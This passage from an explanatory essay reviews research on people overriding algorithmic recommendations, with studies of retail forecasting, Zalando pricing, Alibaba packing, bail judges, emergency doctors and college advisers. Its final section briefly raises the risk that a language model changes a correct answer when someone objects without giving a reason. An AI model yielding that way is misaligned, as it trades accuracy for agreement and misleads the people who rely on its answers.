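The system's forecast looks perfect because the shop ran out after selling exactly 90. The baker's forecast has an error of 10 but earns €10 more. If each croissant cost €1.20 to make, the system's number would earn more, €72 against €68. An extra croissant is worth baking if the chance of selling it is greater than its cost divided by its price. At a cost of €0.50, the minimum chance is 25 per cent, so the bakery should bake more than it expects to sell.

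Empty shelves also distort the records from which a system learns, so even quick feedback can mislead. The sales data show 90 croissants sold but not the ten customers who left without one, so a program fitted to those data may underestimate demand again the next day. The assistant who turned those customers away knows about them, but the system can use that knowledge only if there is somewhere to record it. Fahse and Schmitt studied a single business over nearly six years, and other things may have reduced its sales, so lower forecasts are a plausible but unproven cause of the decline.

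A field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops provides stronger evidence that overrides can raise profits. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* compared full automation with a system in which merchants could change the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used. Profits were 4.92 per cent higher on average when merchants could make changes. The benefit depended on the product's profit margin, how long it had been on the market and the size of its supplier. The study also measured accuracy, and confirmed that accuracy and profit can each improve without the other. Merchants could add what they knew about demand to the forecast, while the algorithm still calculated how much stock to hold.

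### Planners who raise forecasts and planners who cut them

Supermarkets face the bakery's problem across thousands of products. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examines 30 million AI forecasts from 2019 for a large European retailer, each covering one product in one store on one day. Planners changed roughly 5 per cent of them, and only half of the changes made the forecast more accurate, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an article from KLU, the German university where two of the researchers worked.

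Large increases, such as doubling the forecast, were common and often wrong. Large cuts were rarer but generally more accurate. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) reports the same pattern in a reanalysis of about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Increases were more likely to make forecasts worse, while cuts, especially large ones, usually improved them.

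Kai Hoberg, one of the supermarket researchers, blames excessive optimism for the bad increases. Planners may also raise a forecast because they would rather have leftover stock than an empty shelf. Such an increase counts as a mistake in an accuracy test even if the planner knew the extra stock would probably not sell. Cutting a forecast risks an empty shelf, so planners may wait for a good reason, such as roadworks outside the store. A company can correct planners' optimism, but if they are protecting against shortages, it should let them set spare stock separately from the forecast.

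Planners also adjusted for things the system had already accounted for. If the AI has raised a forecast for ice cream from 100 to 150 because of hot weather, a planner who sees the weather report and adds another 50 has counted the heat twice. Economists call this correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) discusses this error and presents a mathematical model in which the value of an AI recommendation depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. The ice cream example is the reverse case, because the planner's weather report adds nothing to the information the AI has already used.

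Planners did better when they knew something the AI didn't, such as a local event or a competitor's plans. They could then improve the forecast more than 70 per cent of the time, according to KLU. But Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of such information. They seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or not very informative cues. Planners may seldom have valuable information, or they may give it too little weight. Researchers can't tell which from records of forecasts and sales unless planners also record what they knew.

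Some planners change a forecast to satisfy somebody else. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who used a predictive model to stock independently owned stores. The owners worried more about cash than the managers did, and saw the model as a ploy to sell them more goods. Managers tended to give way to them, which made the forecasts worse. The override record would not show whether a manager had cut a forecast to appease an owner or because of roadworks.

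How a company describes its forecasting system can also affect how people adjust its forecasts. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional model with an AI system. In both the experiments and the retailer's data, people lowered forecasts that had been running too high and raised those that had been running too low. They reacted more strongly when the poor forecasts came from AI, which the paper attributes to higher expectations. As a system improved, people changed its forecasts less.

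McKinley and colleagues also found that planners at the retailer made larger adjustments to AI forecasts overall, but participants in the laboratory did not. The laboratory results are better evidence about the label's effect, because the retailer changed its system as well as the name, and planners may have made larger changes because the new system was unfamiliar. Either way, a company that oversells its AI could provoke more overrides when the system makes ordinary mistakes.

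Companies can use the patterns in past changes to improve later ones. Fildes and colleagues found that statistically correcting the bias in adjusted forecasts made them more accurate. For example, if planners' increases have typically been twice as large as needed, the company could apply half of each new increase. A second person could also check the change. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025), in *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, ran two experiments on how the presentation of guidance affected supervisors' choices between the AI's forecast and the planner's revision. A supervisor could reasonably be stricter about large increases than about large cuts, but would still need to ask why, because a planner who doubles a forecast may know about a festival.

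### Blocking managers' discounts at Zalando

Researchers at the online fashion retailer Zalando tested whether a company can block bad overrides before they take effect (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*). Zalando's algorithm sets a discount of up to 70 per cent for each product in each country every week. The managers of each clothing category can replace the algorithm's price, but only with a lower one. Their changes affected about 7 per cent of daily prices and 15 per cent of revenue.

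Managers follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they handle so many products that they always apply the same discount in every country, even where customers would have paid more. Some also said they distrusted the algorithm because they could not see how it worked. So an override could reflect useful knowledge, a shortcut or vague confidence.

Huelden and colleagues rated each proposed override by comparing the profit margins that the company's forecasts predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. In their first experiment, they took the worst-rated half of the overrides, covering about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random selection for 15 days. The managers did not know about the experiment. In the second, which covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days, the researchers blocked every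 override in the treatment group, whatever its rating. The table shows how blocking affected products for which managers had proposed a change.

| Overrides blocked | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-rated half | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| All | +14% | −38% | No clear change |

The profit increase in the first experiment looks enormous partly because profit without the block was probably small. Huelden and colleagues split those overrides into two groups by rating, and one group would have made a loss. In the second experiment, blocking the better-rated half of the overrides reduced profit. Blocking the worse-rated half seemed to increase it, but that result could have been due to chance. Zalando could therefore expect to earn more by filtering the managers' changes than by accepting or rejecting them all.

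It is less clear what the good overrides contributed. The ratings came from the company's own forecasts, so a manager who knew of a trend the forecasts had missed got no credit for it and could even be rated poorly. A manager's price could still rate better than the algorithm's because Zalando restricts the algorithm, for example by limiting how much it can change a price in a week, and managers can exceed those limits. Huelden and colleagues think that when an override was profitable, the manager had often chosen a bigger discount than the algorithm could make, and the forecast supported it. If so, the manager provided a second opinion that made it safe to exceed the limit, and not necessarily new information.

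Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Managers sometimes lowered prices because they thought the company had too much of a product, and blocking those cuts reduced sales sharply. The unsold clothes may need a larger discount at the end of the season, after the experiment has finished. The results support blocking the worst-rated overrides, but a longer trial would better show how much profit this adds.

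### Packers who reach for a bigger box

Workers at the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, follow instructions from algorithms on which box to use for an order and in what sequence to pack the items. The algorithms are designed to minimise wasted space. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, typically by switching to a larger box. These changes took extra time and used more material.

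Sun and colleagues distinguish two causes of deviation from the algorithm's instructions. An information deviation occurs when the worker has information the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. For example, a worker might see that a coat folds flat when the algorithm has treated it as a rigid block. A complexity deviation occurs when the worker cannot follow the instruction exactly, or does not want to. An algorithm may find a way to fit nine awkward items into a small box, but the worker has to put each one in the right place at the right angle, so a correct solution may still be a bad instruction for someone with hundreds of orders to pack.

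The cause of a deviation determines what a designer should change. After an information deviation, the designer can correct the item's measurements or record that it folds. After a complexity deviation, the designer has to make the instruction easier to follow, because the measurements were already correct. A complexity deviation doesn't always override the system's conclusion, since the worker may agree that the items fit and object only to the work of fitting them.

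Sun and colleagues trained a machine-learning program on past orders to predict when Alibaba workers would switch to a larger box. Alibaba did not ask the workers for their reasons. If the program predicted a switch, the new algorithm prescribed a larger box from the start. Miller (2020) explains in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the company might spend more on boxes but would save more by avoiding delays.

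The researchers tested the new algorithm by randomly assigning orders to it or to the original. The trial ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018 and involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to the Kellogg School of Management's summary of the study. For packages the program had singled out, workers switched to a larger box 29.5 per cent of the time with the original algorithm and 23.8 per cent of the time with the new one. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5 per cent. Miller reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

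The program identified difficult orders well, since workers changed the box for these about five times as often as they departed from instructions overall. But with the original algorithm, workers did not switch to a larger box for about 70 per cent of the selected packages, so the new algorithm prescribed larger boxes for many orders that workers would have packed in the smaller ones. If cardboard is cheap, the time saved justifies the extra material. More accurate predictions would save the same time and waste less cardboard.

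Changing instructions to match predicted overrides works here because a slightly larger box does little harm. Suppressing a drug warning just because doctors usually dismiss it would be dangerous, since doctors can be wrong in large numbers, as they were about kidney alerts in one of the hospital studies. Before adapting a system to people's behaviour, a designer has to decide that the behaviour is acceptable. Alibaba could do that by comparing packing time with the cost of boxes.

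Amazon instead responded to overrides by planning stricter enforcement. Its software for moving warehouse staff between tasks rechecks staffing every few minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Managers were overriding, disabling or avoiding it, according to internal documents and messages obtained by Business Insider and summarised in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026). Stricter enforcement could work if managers are overriding the software out of habit or because they dislike being told what to do. But if they know, for example, that a worker is not trained for the new task, enforcement would stop the overrides without fixing the instructions.

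### Splitting the difference with an algorithm

A packer has to choose one box or another, but a planner who disagrees with a forecast of 100 can settle on 110. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend to make this kind of compromise in every case, whether or not they know something the algorithm does not. They call the habit naive advice weighting. A person makes a forecast of their own and takes a weighted average of the two:

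final forecast = *w* × own forecast + (1 − *w*) × algorithm's forecast

People mistakenly use the same weight, *w*, every time, so they stay too close to the algorithm when they have valuable information and move too far from it when they have none.

A hypothetical bakery uses an algorithm that forecasts demand for 100 rolls every day. This is exactly right on nine days out of ten. On the tenth, customers want 160 rolls because of a street festival, which the algorithm has no input for. The baker's own forecasts are always off by 20. They are 80 or 120 on ordinary days and 140 on the festival day, when the baker adds 40 rolls for the crowd. The table compares four ways of using the two forecasts.

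| Method | Error on each ordinary day | Error on the festival day | Total error over ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Baker alone | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Average of the two | 10 | 40 | 130 |
| Algorithm, plus 40 for the festival | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Averaging the baker's forecasts with the algorithm's more than doubles the algorithm's total error. On ordinary days, the average includes half of each mistake the baker makes. On the festival day, it loses half of the baker's useful correction, giving 120 when the baker forecast 140.

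The baker needs a weight that changes with the information available, because choosing a different fixed weight would not solve the problem. With a weight of *w* on the baker's forecast, the total error is 180*w* on the nine ordinary days and 60 − 40*w* on the festival day, or 60 + 140*w* altogether, so any weight above zero does worse than the algorithm alone. If more than a third of the days had festivals, the baker's forecasts would beat the algorithm's, but adding the festival allowance to the algorithm's forecast would still beat both.

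People may average the two forecasts here because averaging works well in other situations. If two equally good forecasters make independent mistakes, one will often be too high when the other is too low, so their average is typically more accurate than either forecaster alone. In the bakery, the algorithm already predicts ordinary demand better than the baker. The baker can add only the effect of the festival, but the baker's overall forecast mixes that effect with a rough guess about everything else.

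Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their theory in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. As expected, participants tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, which increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. Participants became better at judging when to depart from its forecast, and the error fell by 25 per cent. In a third, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and base any change only on information the algorithm lacked, which reduced the error by 34 per cent.

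*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that designers of forecasting programs should ask people how far to move the algorithm's forecast to account for information it does not use, rather than ask them for a complete forecast. The paper calls the answer a private information adjustment. In the bakery, it would be zero on ordinary days and 40 on the day of the festival. The paper proves, for simplified models of forecasting, that asking for this adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. In the example, most of the error comes from the baker's rough guess about ordinary demand, which this method leaves out of the calculation.

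The theory fits the experiments better than it fits workplaces. Planners at the supermarket chain left about 95 per cent of the AI's forecasts unchanged, so they were not averaging in every case. They could not have looked at each of the 30 million forecasts, whereas participants in the experiment had only 20 products. Averaging may still describe what planners do with the forecasts they notice. They often focused on expensive products, but a high price does not mean that the planner knows something the AI doesn't.

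A planner at work also has to find out which information is private. The supermarket planners who raised forecasts for hot weather may have thought the AI lacked this information. Asking them for a private information adjustment would not have prevented the mistake unless they knew that the weather was already an input. The retailer could show them a list of inputs beside each forecast without revealing how the algorithm works.

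## Bail judges and college advisers: testing whether overrides add knowledge

A court cannot find out whether a defendant it kept in jail would have stayed out of trouble, so it cannot check an override the way a shop can compare a changed forecast with its sales. The judge may also never have said why they thought the algorithm was wrong. Researchers have found ways to test whether such overrides add knowledge without asking anyone for a reason. One method compares a judge's results with those of an equally lenient algorithm. Another swaps decisions between people whose inputs to the algorithm are identical and checks whether errors increase.

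### What bail judges decide

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023; in print 2025) studied 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime before the case ends.

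An algorithm scored these risks from 1 to 6, using facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommended detention for the roughly 16 per cent of defendants with the highest score for new crime, and release for everyone else. The judge received a report with the scores and the facts behind them. It also included facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's race, address and telephone number, a description of the charges, and any warning from the court's own staff. Judges usually decided from this report, before a video hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes. The researchers could therefore see most of the information that the judges had and the algorithm did not use, which is rare in studies of overrides.

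Judges could override the algorithm for any reason. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing, and 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining went free. Some of these cases may not have been deliberate overrides, because the researchers counted defendants as released if they paid money bail and as detained if they did not. Of those who went free against the algorithm's recommendation, 82 per cent had paid bail. If a judge set bail high to keep someone in jail and the defendant paid it, the case would count as a lenient override.

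### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

If two judges ranked defendants in the same order of risk, the stricter one would have a lower rate of misconduct among released defendants just from releasing fewer people. Because that rate is not a fair measure of skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared the result with what would have happened if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrode the algorithm only to be stricter or more lenient would do as well as the algorithm in this comparison, so any difference comes from choosing different people to release.

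A judge's overrides are hard to test because when the judge detains low-scoring defendants, nobody knows what they would have done if released. Researchers can't assume they would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores, because the judge may have had a good reason to detain them.

The judges worked in rotating shifts, so chance largely determined which judge heard a case, and each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The researchers could therefore learn how nearly all low-scoring defendants behaved by looking at a judge who released nearly all of them, and could estimate the rest by extending the trend across judges.

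The following numbers are invented. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 defendants have low scores, and three judges each see a random sample of them.

| Judge | Low-scoring defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 11% |
| C | 90% | 12% |
| Trend extended to full release | 100% | 13% |

If the court released all 800 low-scoring defendants, about 13 per cent of them, or 104 people, would commit misconduct. Judge C also releases 800 of every 1,000 defendants, but 720 of them have low scores and 80 have high scores. If 112 of them commit misconduct, the judge's rate is 14 per cent, and Judge C's choices have led to eight more cases of misconduct without releasing any more people.

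In the real data, Angelova and colleagues fitted a line through the results of all 62 judges and repeated this for nine cut-off scores. They estimated that 11.5 per cent of released defendants would commit misconduct if the court released the lowest-scoring 69 per cent, and 14.7 per cent if it released everyone. The estimates depend on the trend continuing to a 100 per cent release rate, but many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants, so the researchers often did not have to extend it far.

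### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Misconduct rates were on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than they would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. That amounts to about 300 additional offences a year. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

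The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more secure than the comparison with chance. When the researchers changed how they extended the trend or adjusted for shifts, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm stayed between 87 and 98 per cent, while the share who did worse than chance ranged from 41 to 92 per cent.

The study's estimates imply that judges did worse than chance, detaining people who were safer on average than those they released. Misconduct was 15.9 per cent among released defendants but would have been 14.7 per cent if everyone had gone free, so only about 9 per cent of the detained defendants would have committed any. However, the margin of error is wide enough that the detained defendants could have been the riskier group. Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate, as Angelova and colleagues point out, but it would have increased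 the number of defendants committing misconduct from about 132 to 147 in every 1,000, because more people would have been free.

Some of the differences between judges persisted over time. For 54 judges, the researchers used the first half of each judge's cases to predict performance in the second half. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's was, on average, 0.69 points worse. But the best judges may have outperformed the city's algorithm partly because it was a simple points system. 95 per cent of judges did worse than a more sophisticated algorithm that the researchers built from the same inputs.

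### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best 10 per cent, so Angelova and colleagues compared the 19 judges most likely to be good with the other 43. At the same release rates, the 19 judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the other 43 had a rate 3.5 points higher than the algorithm's.

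The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used. The researchers trained a program to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone, and the two imitations performed almost identically. The stronger judges did better than their imitation, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the stronger judges used private information well and that the others mostly added noise when they tried to use it. Because the researchers had grouped the judges by their results, some of the stronger judges may just have been lucky, which would also have helped them beat their imitation.

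The pretrial reports contain some clues about how the groups used private information. The weaker judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release a defendant with an out-of-state address than an otherwise similar defendant, while the stronger judges were 3 points less likely. Such an address was not a strong predictor of misconduct. The weaker judges also gave too little weight to staff warnings that did predict misconduct, such as a warning that a defendant posed a threat to a witness.

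The stronger judges set money bail less often and were more likely to order supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, which suggests another explanation for their results. If treatment keeps some defendants out of trouble, a judge who orders it will see less misconduct among released defendants without being any better at predicting who is dangerous. The comparison with the algorithm cannot separate the effect of treatment from better prediction, because it treats every kind of release as the same decision.

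Judges also reacted to shocking cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Sometimes a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a crime such as homicide or rape while awaiting trial for something else. A different judge had usually released that person. The release rate of the judge who heard the case was 5.4 percentage points lower for other defendants over the next four shifts. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. Release rates recovered by the fourth shift, and the researchers found no measurable change in misconduct among those released.

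This may be how an unreliable gut feeling forms. The judge may sincerely sense danger in the next defendant, but the feeling comes from the previous case, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. After a shocking case, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points while the stronger judges' hardly changed, though this difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Finally, the researchers asked judges how important 19 factors were when they decided whether to set money bail. Among the 28 who answered, the stronger judges tended to give less weight than the others to race and more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. The two groups gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used. These answers fit the court records, but they come from a small group and may not reflect how the judges actually decided.

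Years of experience did not predict which group a judge belonged to. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that reliable intuition requires clear feedback, since a judge can never learn whether a detained defendant would have behaved well. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the stronger group.

### Whether the judges had other aims

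A judge can look unskilled in this comparison simply by pursuing a different goal from the algorithm's, as a judge might who accepts more missed court dates to prevent more violence. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with other definitions of misconduct. The algorithm outperformed 76 per cent of judges when the researchers counted only missed court dates, 89 per cent for new arrests and 94 per cent for arrests for violent crime. The figure was 91 per cent when they weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society.

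Some judges might instead have given up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. The researchers compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so the less accurate ones were not sacrificing accuracy for equality. Other judges might have favoured a particular kind of defendant, such as young people. If so, they should still have done about as well as the algorithm when choosing within that group. But at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm in each group the researchers examined, whether defined by race, age, education or type of charge.

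These checks make it unlikely that different aims explain most of the results, but they don't cover every possible aim. A judge may release a defendant who would otherwise lose a job or leave children without care, and the researchers did not test for that. The comparison also doesn't identify the reason for any single override or show whether that override was right.

### Fear of blame

Judges may also want to protect themselves. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, points out that people can see a judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when the judge detains someone who would have been harmless. A judge who fears blame may therefore detain defendants, or set bail they cannot pay, while privately agreeing with the algorithm that they are low-risk.

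*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found evidence of this motive in Kentucky, where judges already had an algorithm's rating of each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In the months before June 2011, about 90 per cent of cases had a low or moderate rating, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 per cent of those. Then a new law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The scoring method stayed the same, so if judges cared only about the predictions, the recommendation should have made no difference.

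Judges began releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail about 50 per cent more often. Albright compared these cases with high-risk ones, for which the law made no recommendation. Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cut-off, where a score of 13 counted as moderate risk and 14 as high.

Part of the increase occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk rating, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80 per cent of cases, and concluded that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the cut-off. As a check, Albright looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new about them from a low-risk rating, yet the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

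Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made leniency safer for the judge, because the legislature would now share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. Albright inferred this motive from judges' decisions, so the evidence for it is indirect. Judges may instead have felt obliged to follow the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to accept a suggested answer. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* presents a mathematical model in which a judge or doctor treats the recommendation as the default and is reluctant to depart from it, whatever they believe about the case.

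A recommendation that protects judges from blame can also discourage good overrides. A judge with good reason to think that a defendant rated low-risk is dangerous has less incentive to override the recommendation, because following it protects the judge even if the defendant offends. Fear of blame also complicates the comparison at equal release rates. If it makes a judge equally stricter with everyone, the comparison removes its effect. But if the judge mainly detains people whose crimes would make headlines, those people may not be the most likely to offend, and the judge will look bad at predicting misconduct.

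### Swapping decisions between matching cases

A person can be less accurate than an algorithm overall and still know something that isn't in its data, like the baker who knew about the street festival. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a test for such knowledge. They pair cases that look identical in the algorithm's data, swap the human decisions within some pairs, and check whether the decisions then match the outcomes less well.

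In an invented example, there are four pairs of hospital patients. The two patients in each pair have the same values for everything the algorithm uses. A decision counts as correct if the doctor admitted a patient who turned out to need hospital care or sent home one who did not.

| Pair | First patient | Second patient | Errors before the swap | Errors after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admitted, needed care | Sent home, did not | 0 | 2 |
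| 2 | Admitted, did not need care | Sent home, needed it | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Admitted, needed care | Admitted, did not | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Admitted, did not need care | Sent home, did not | 1 | 1 |

Only pairs 1 and 2 are informative, because swapping the decisions changes the number of errors only when both the decisions and the outcomes differ. In pair 1 the doctor correctly distinguished two patients whom the algorithm could not tell apart, and in pair 2 the doctor got two such patients the wrong way round. If doctors know nothing beyond the algorithm's inputs, both kinds of pair should be equally common. If the doctor was right in six of ten informative pairs, someone guessing would do at least that well 38 per cent of the time. If the doctor was right in all ten, the chance of matching that by guessing is 1 in 1,024.

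In statistical notation, the test tries to reject the hypothesis

*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

where *Y* is the outcome, *Ŷ* is the person's decision and *X* is everything the algorithm uses. The formula means that for cases with the same inputs, knowing the decision does not help to predict the outcome. If the data contradict this, the decisions contain information that no algorithm limited to those inputs could supply, however sophisticated it was. The miscalculated child-protection scores could not show this, because staff had access to the correct inputs.

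### Emergency patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds points for nine facts, including blood test results, blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted a patient as needing admission if they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days. About 42 per cent of patients met this definition.

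| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who did not need admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score was right more often than the doctors at all three cut-offs in the table. A cut-off of 7 gave the most correct decisions but would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed admission, which few doctors would accept. A cut-off of 2 is a more credible alternative to the doctors' judgment, because it missed only slightly more of these patients than the doctors did and admitted far fewer people unnecessarily. A hospital that looked only at these figures might reasonably decide to let the score override its doctors'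 decisions.

For the swap test, Alur and colleagues formed 1,808 pairs of patients with matching or nearly matching inputs. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have increased errors in 66 pairs and reduced them in only 4. Among 1,000 pairs that matched exactly, the counts were 42 and 2. Guesswork would produce such a result less than once in 1,000 tries. The doctors therefore knew something that the nine inputs did not capture, which the hospital would lose if it relied on those inputs alone. That knowledge made a difference in only about 4 per cent of the 1,808 pairs. In most of the others, the doctors had probably admitted both patients.

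The test does not show what the doctors knew. Blood thinners, for example, make severe bleeding more likely, but the score leaves them out and the patient's record may not list them. A doctor who asked about them would have had context that the score was missing. Another doctor might have reacted to how a patient looked, which is closer to tacit knowledge or gut feeling. Or the doctors may have read the blood results more precisely than the score does. The score puts each measurement into a band, so two patients can fall into the same bands even though one has lost more blood. A better algorithm could use the exact figure. The researchers report similar results with other definitions of the inputs, so more precise reading is less likely to be the whole explanation.

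The doctors' decisions could also have affected the outcomes. Urgent treatment in hospital counted as proof that admission was right, but a patient had to be in hospital to receive it. If doctors admitted one of two identical patients at random, that patient might be more likely to have the treatment, and the doctors would appear to have known which patient needed admission. Alur and colleagues reduce this problem by counting patients who returned after going home. The problem is also smaller because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on treatment. But Alur and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not account for decisions that change the outcome.

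The method works best when an algorithm has few inputs. Exact matches are easy to find with nine coarse facts, but would be almost impossible to find with the 460 items in the Douglas County child-protection tool. Loose matches are risky because the person may be responding to a recorded difference between the two cases. A negative result also doesn't prove that the person knows nothing extra, since there may be too few informative pairs to tell.

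### College advisers who act on what students tell them

Decisions that change outcomes are a much greater problem in college advising, where the adviser's job is to change the outcome. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied a programme at Georgia State University in which software flagged students at risk of dropping out and advisers decided how to help. In an earlier randomised trial there, students in the programme earned better grades and were 7 percentage points more likely to graduate within six years. The trial could not show how much of this was due to the advisers' own judgement.

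For the new study, Schechtman and colleagues analysed 3,507 meetings with 424 students. Advisers had recorded their actions from a list of 20, such as recommending a timetable or sending a student to career counselling. The researchers paired students who had looked similar when they enrolled, swapped the advisers' actions between them, and checked whether the swapped actions were worse than the real ones at predicting students' grades or their return the next term.

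Five of the 20 adviser actions predicted students' results in ways the enrolment records did not explain. Students whose adviser helped them plan their degree were more likely to get high grades, and those who received a recommended timetable were more likely to return. Lower grades were more common among students whose adviser told them to make an appointment, correct their timetable, or deal with problems in progressing towards their degree.

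These five actions made up 5,615 of the 8,385 that advisers took, so the researchers estimate that two-thirds of all actions were potentially expert. These actions are only potentially expert because the figure includes every use of an action that passed the test, even if the adviser did it out of habit. Advisers recommended a timetable for most students by default.

Schechtman and colleagues set a higher standard for expertise than the swap test does. The action must help the student, the adviser must have chosen it because of a circumstance missing from the algorithm's data, and it must help this student more than it would help a student without that circumstance. They prove that records of inputs, actions and outcomes alone can never establish all three conditions.

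An invented example shows why. Among students with identical records, 40 per cent of those told to make an appointment get high grades, against 60 per cent of the others. Perhaps the adviser picked students who were secretly struggling, and the appointment doubled their chances of high grades from 20 to 40 per cent. Or perhaps the adviser picked students at random, and the appointment wasted study time and cut their chances from 60 to 40 per cent. The grades would be the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the adviser's judgement helped or harmed the students.

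The researchers therefore read the advisers' notes. One adviser had built a timetable around nearby classrooms for a student whose health condition made walking difficult. Another encouraged a student who wanted a break to take a maths course, because postponing it would have put the degree behind schedule. When advisers told students to make an appointment, it was usually because the student had missed one or never booked, and sometimes because the student had no permanent home. The notes support the more charitable explanation for the lower grades, that advisers were choosing students already in difficulty.

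Other explanations in the notes are less impressive. Students often came in to ask for a timetable for the next term, and a student who asks for one probably plans to return whatever the adviser recommends. A university computer could also easily record some of the information that advisers used, such as missed appointments. The researchers had no record of the software's predictions and matched students only on what was known at enrolment. If the software also tracked later grades, an adviser who only responded to its warning could have appeared to have information the software lacked.

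Advisers did not have to write notes, and a note gives only the reason the adviser chose to record. It can show that an adviser knew about a health condition, but not that the timetable improved the student's grades. To test for such an effect, the university could let advisers choose students for a minor action, such as an extra reminder to book an appointment, and then randomly withhold it from half of them. Comparing the two halves would show whether the action helped those students. Repeating the test with students the advisers had not chosen would show whether the advisers had chosen the right ones.

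## Clinicians and programmers who disagree with a language model

A bail judge who disagreed with the court's algorithm could override it, but could not enter a fact it had missed and ask for a new score. With a language model, a person can describe the missing context in ordinary sentences and get an answer that takes it into account. This removes a common cause of overrides if the person can put the reason into words and the model gives it the right weight. A new risk is that the model may change a correct answer when someone objects without giving a reason.

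### Coloured warnings in Nairobi's clinics

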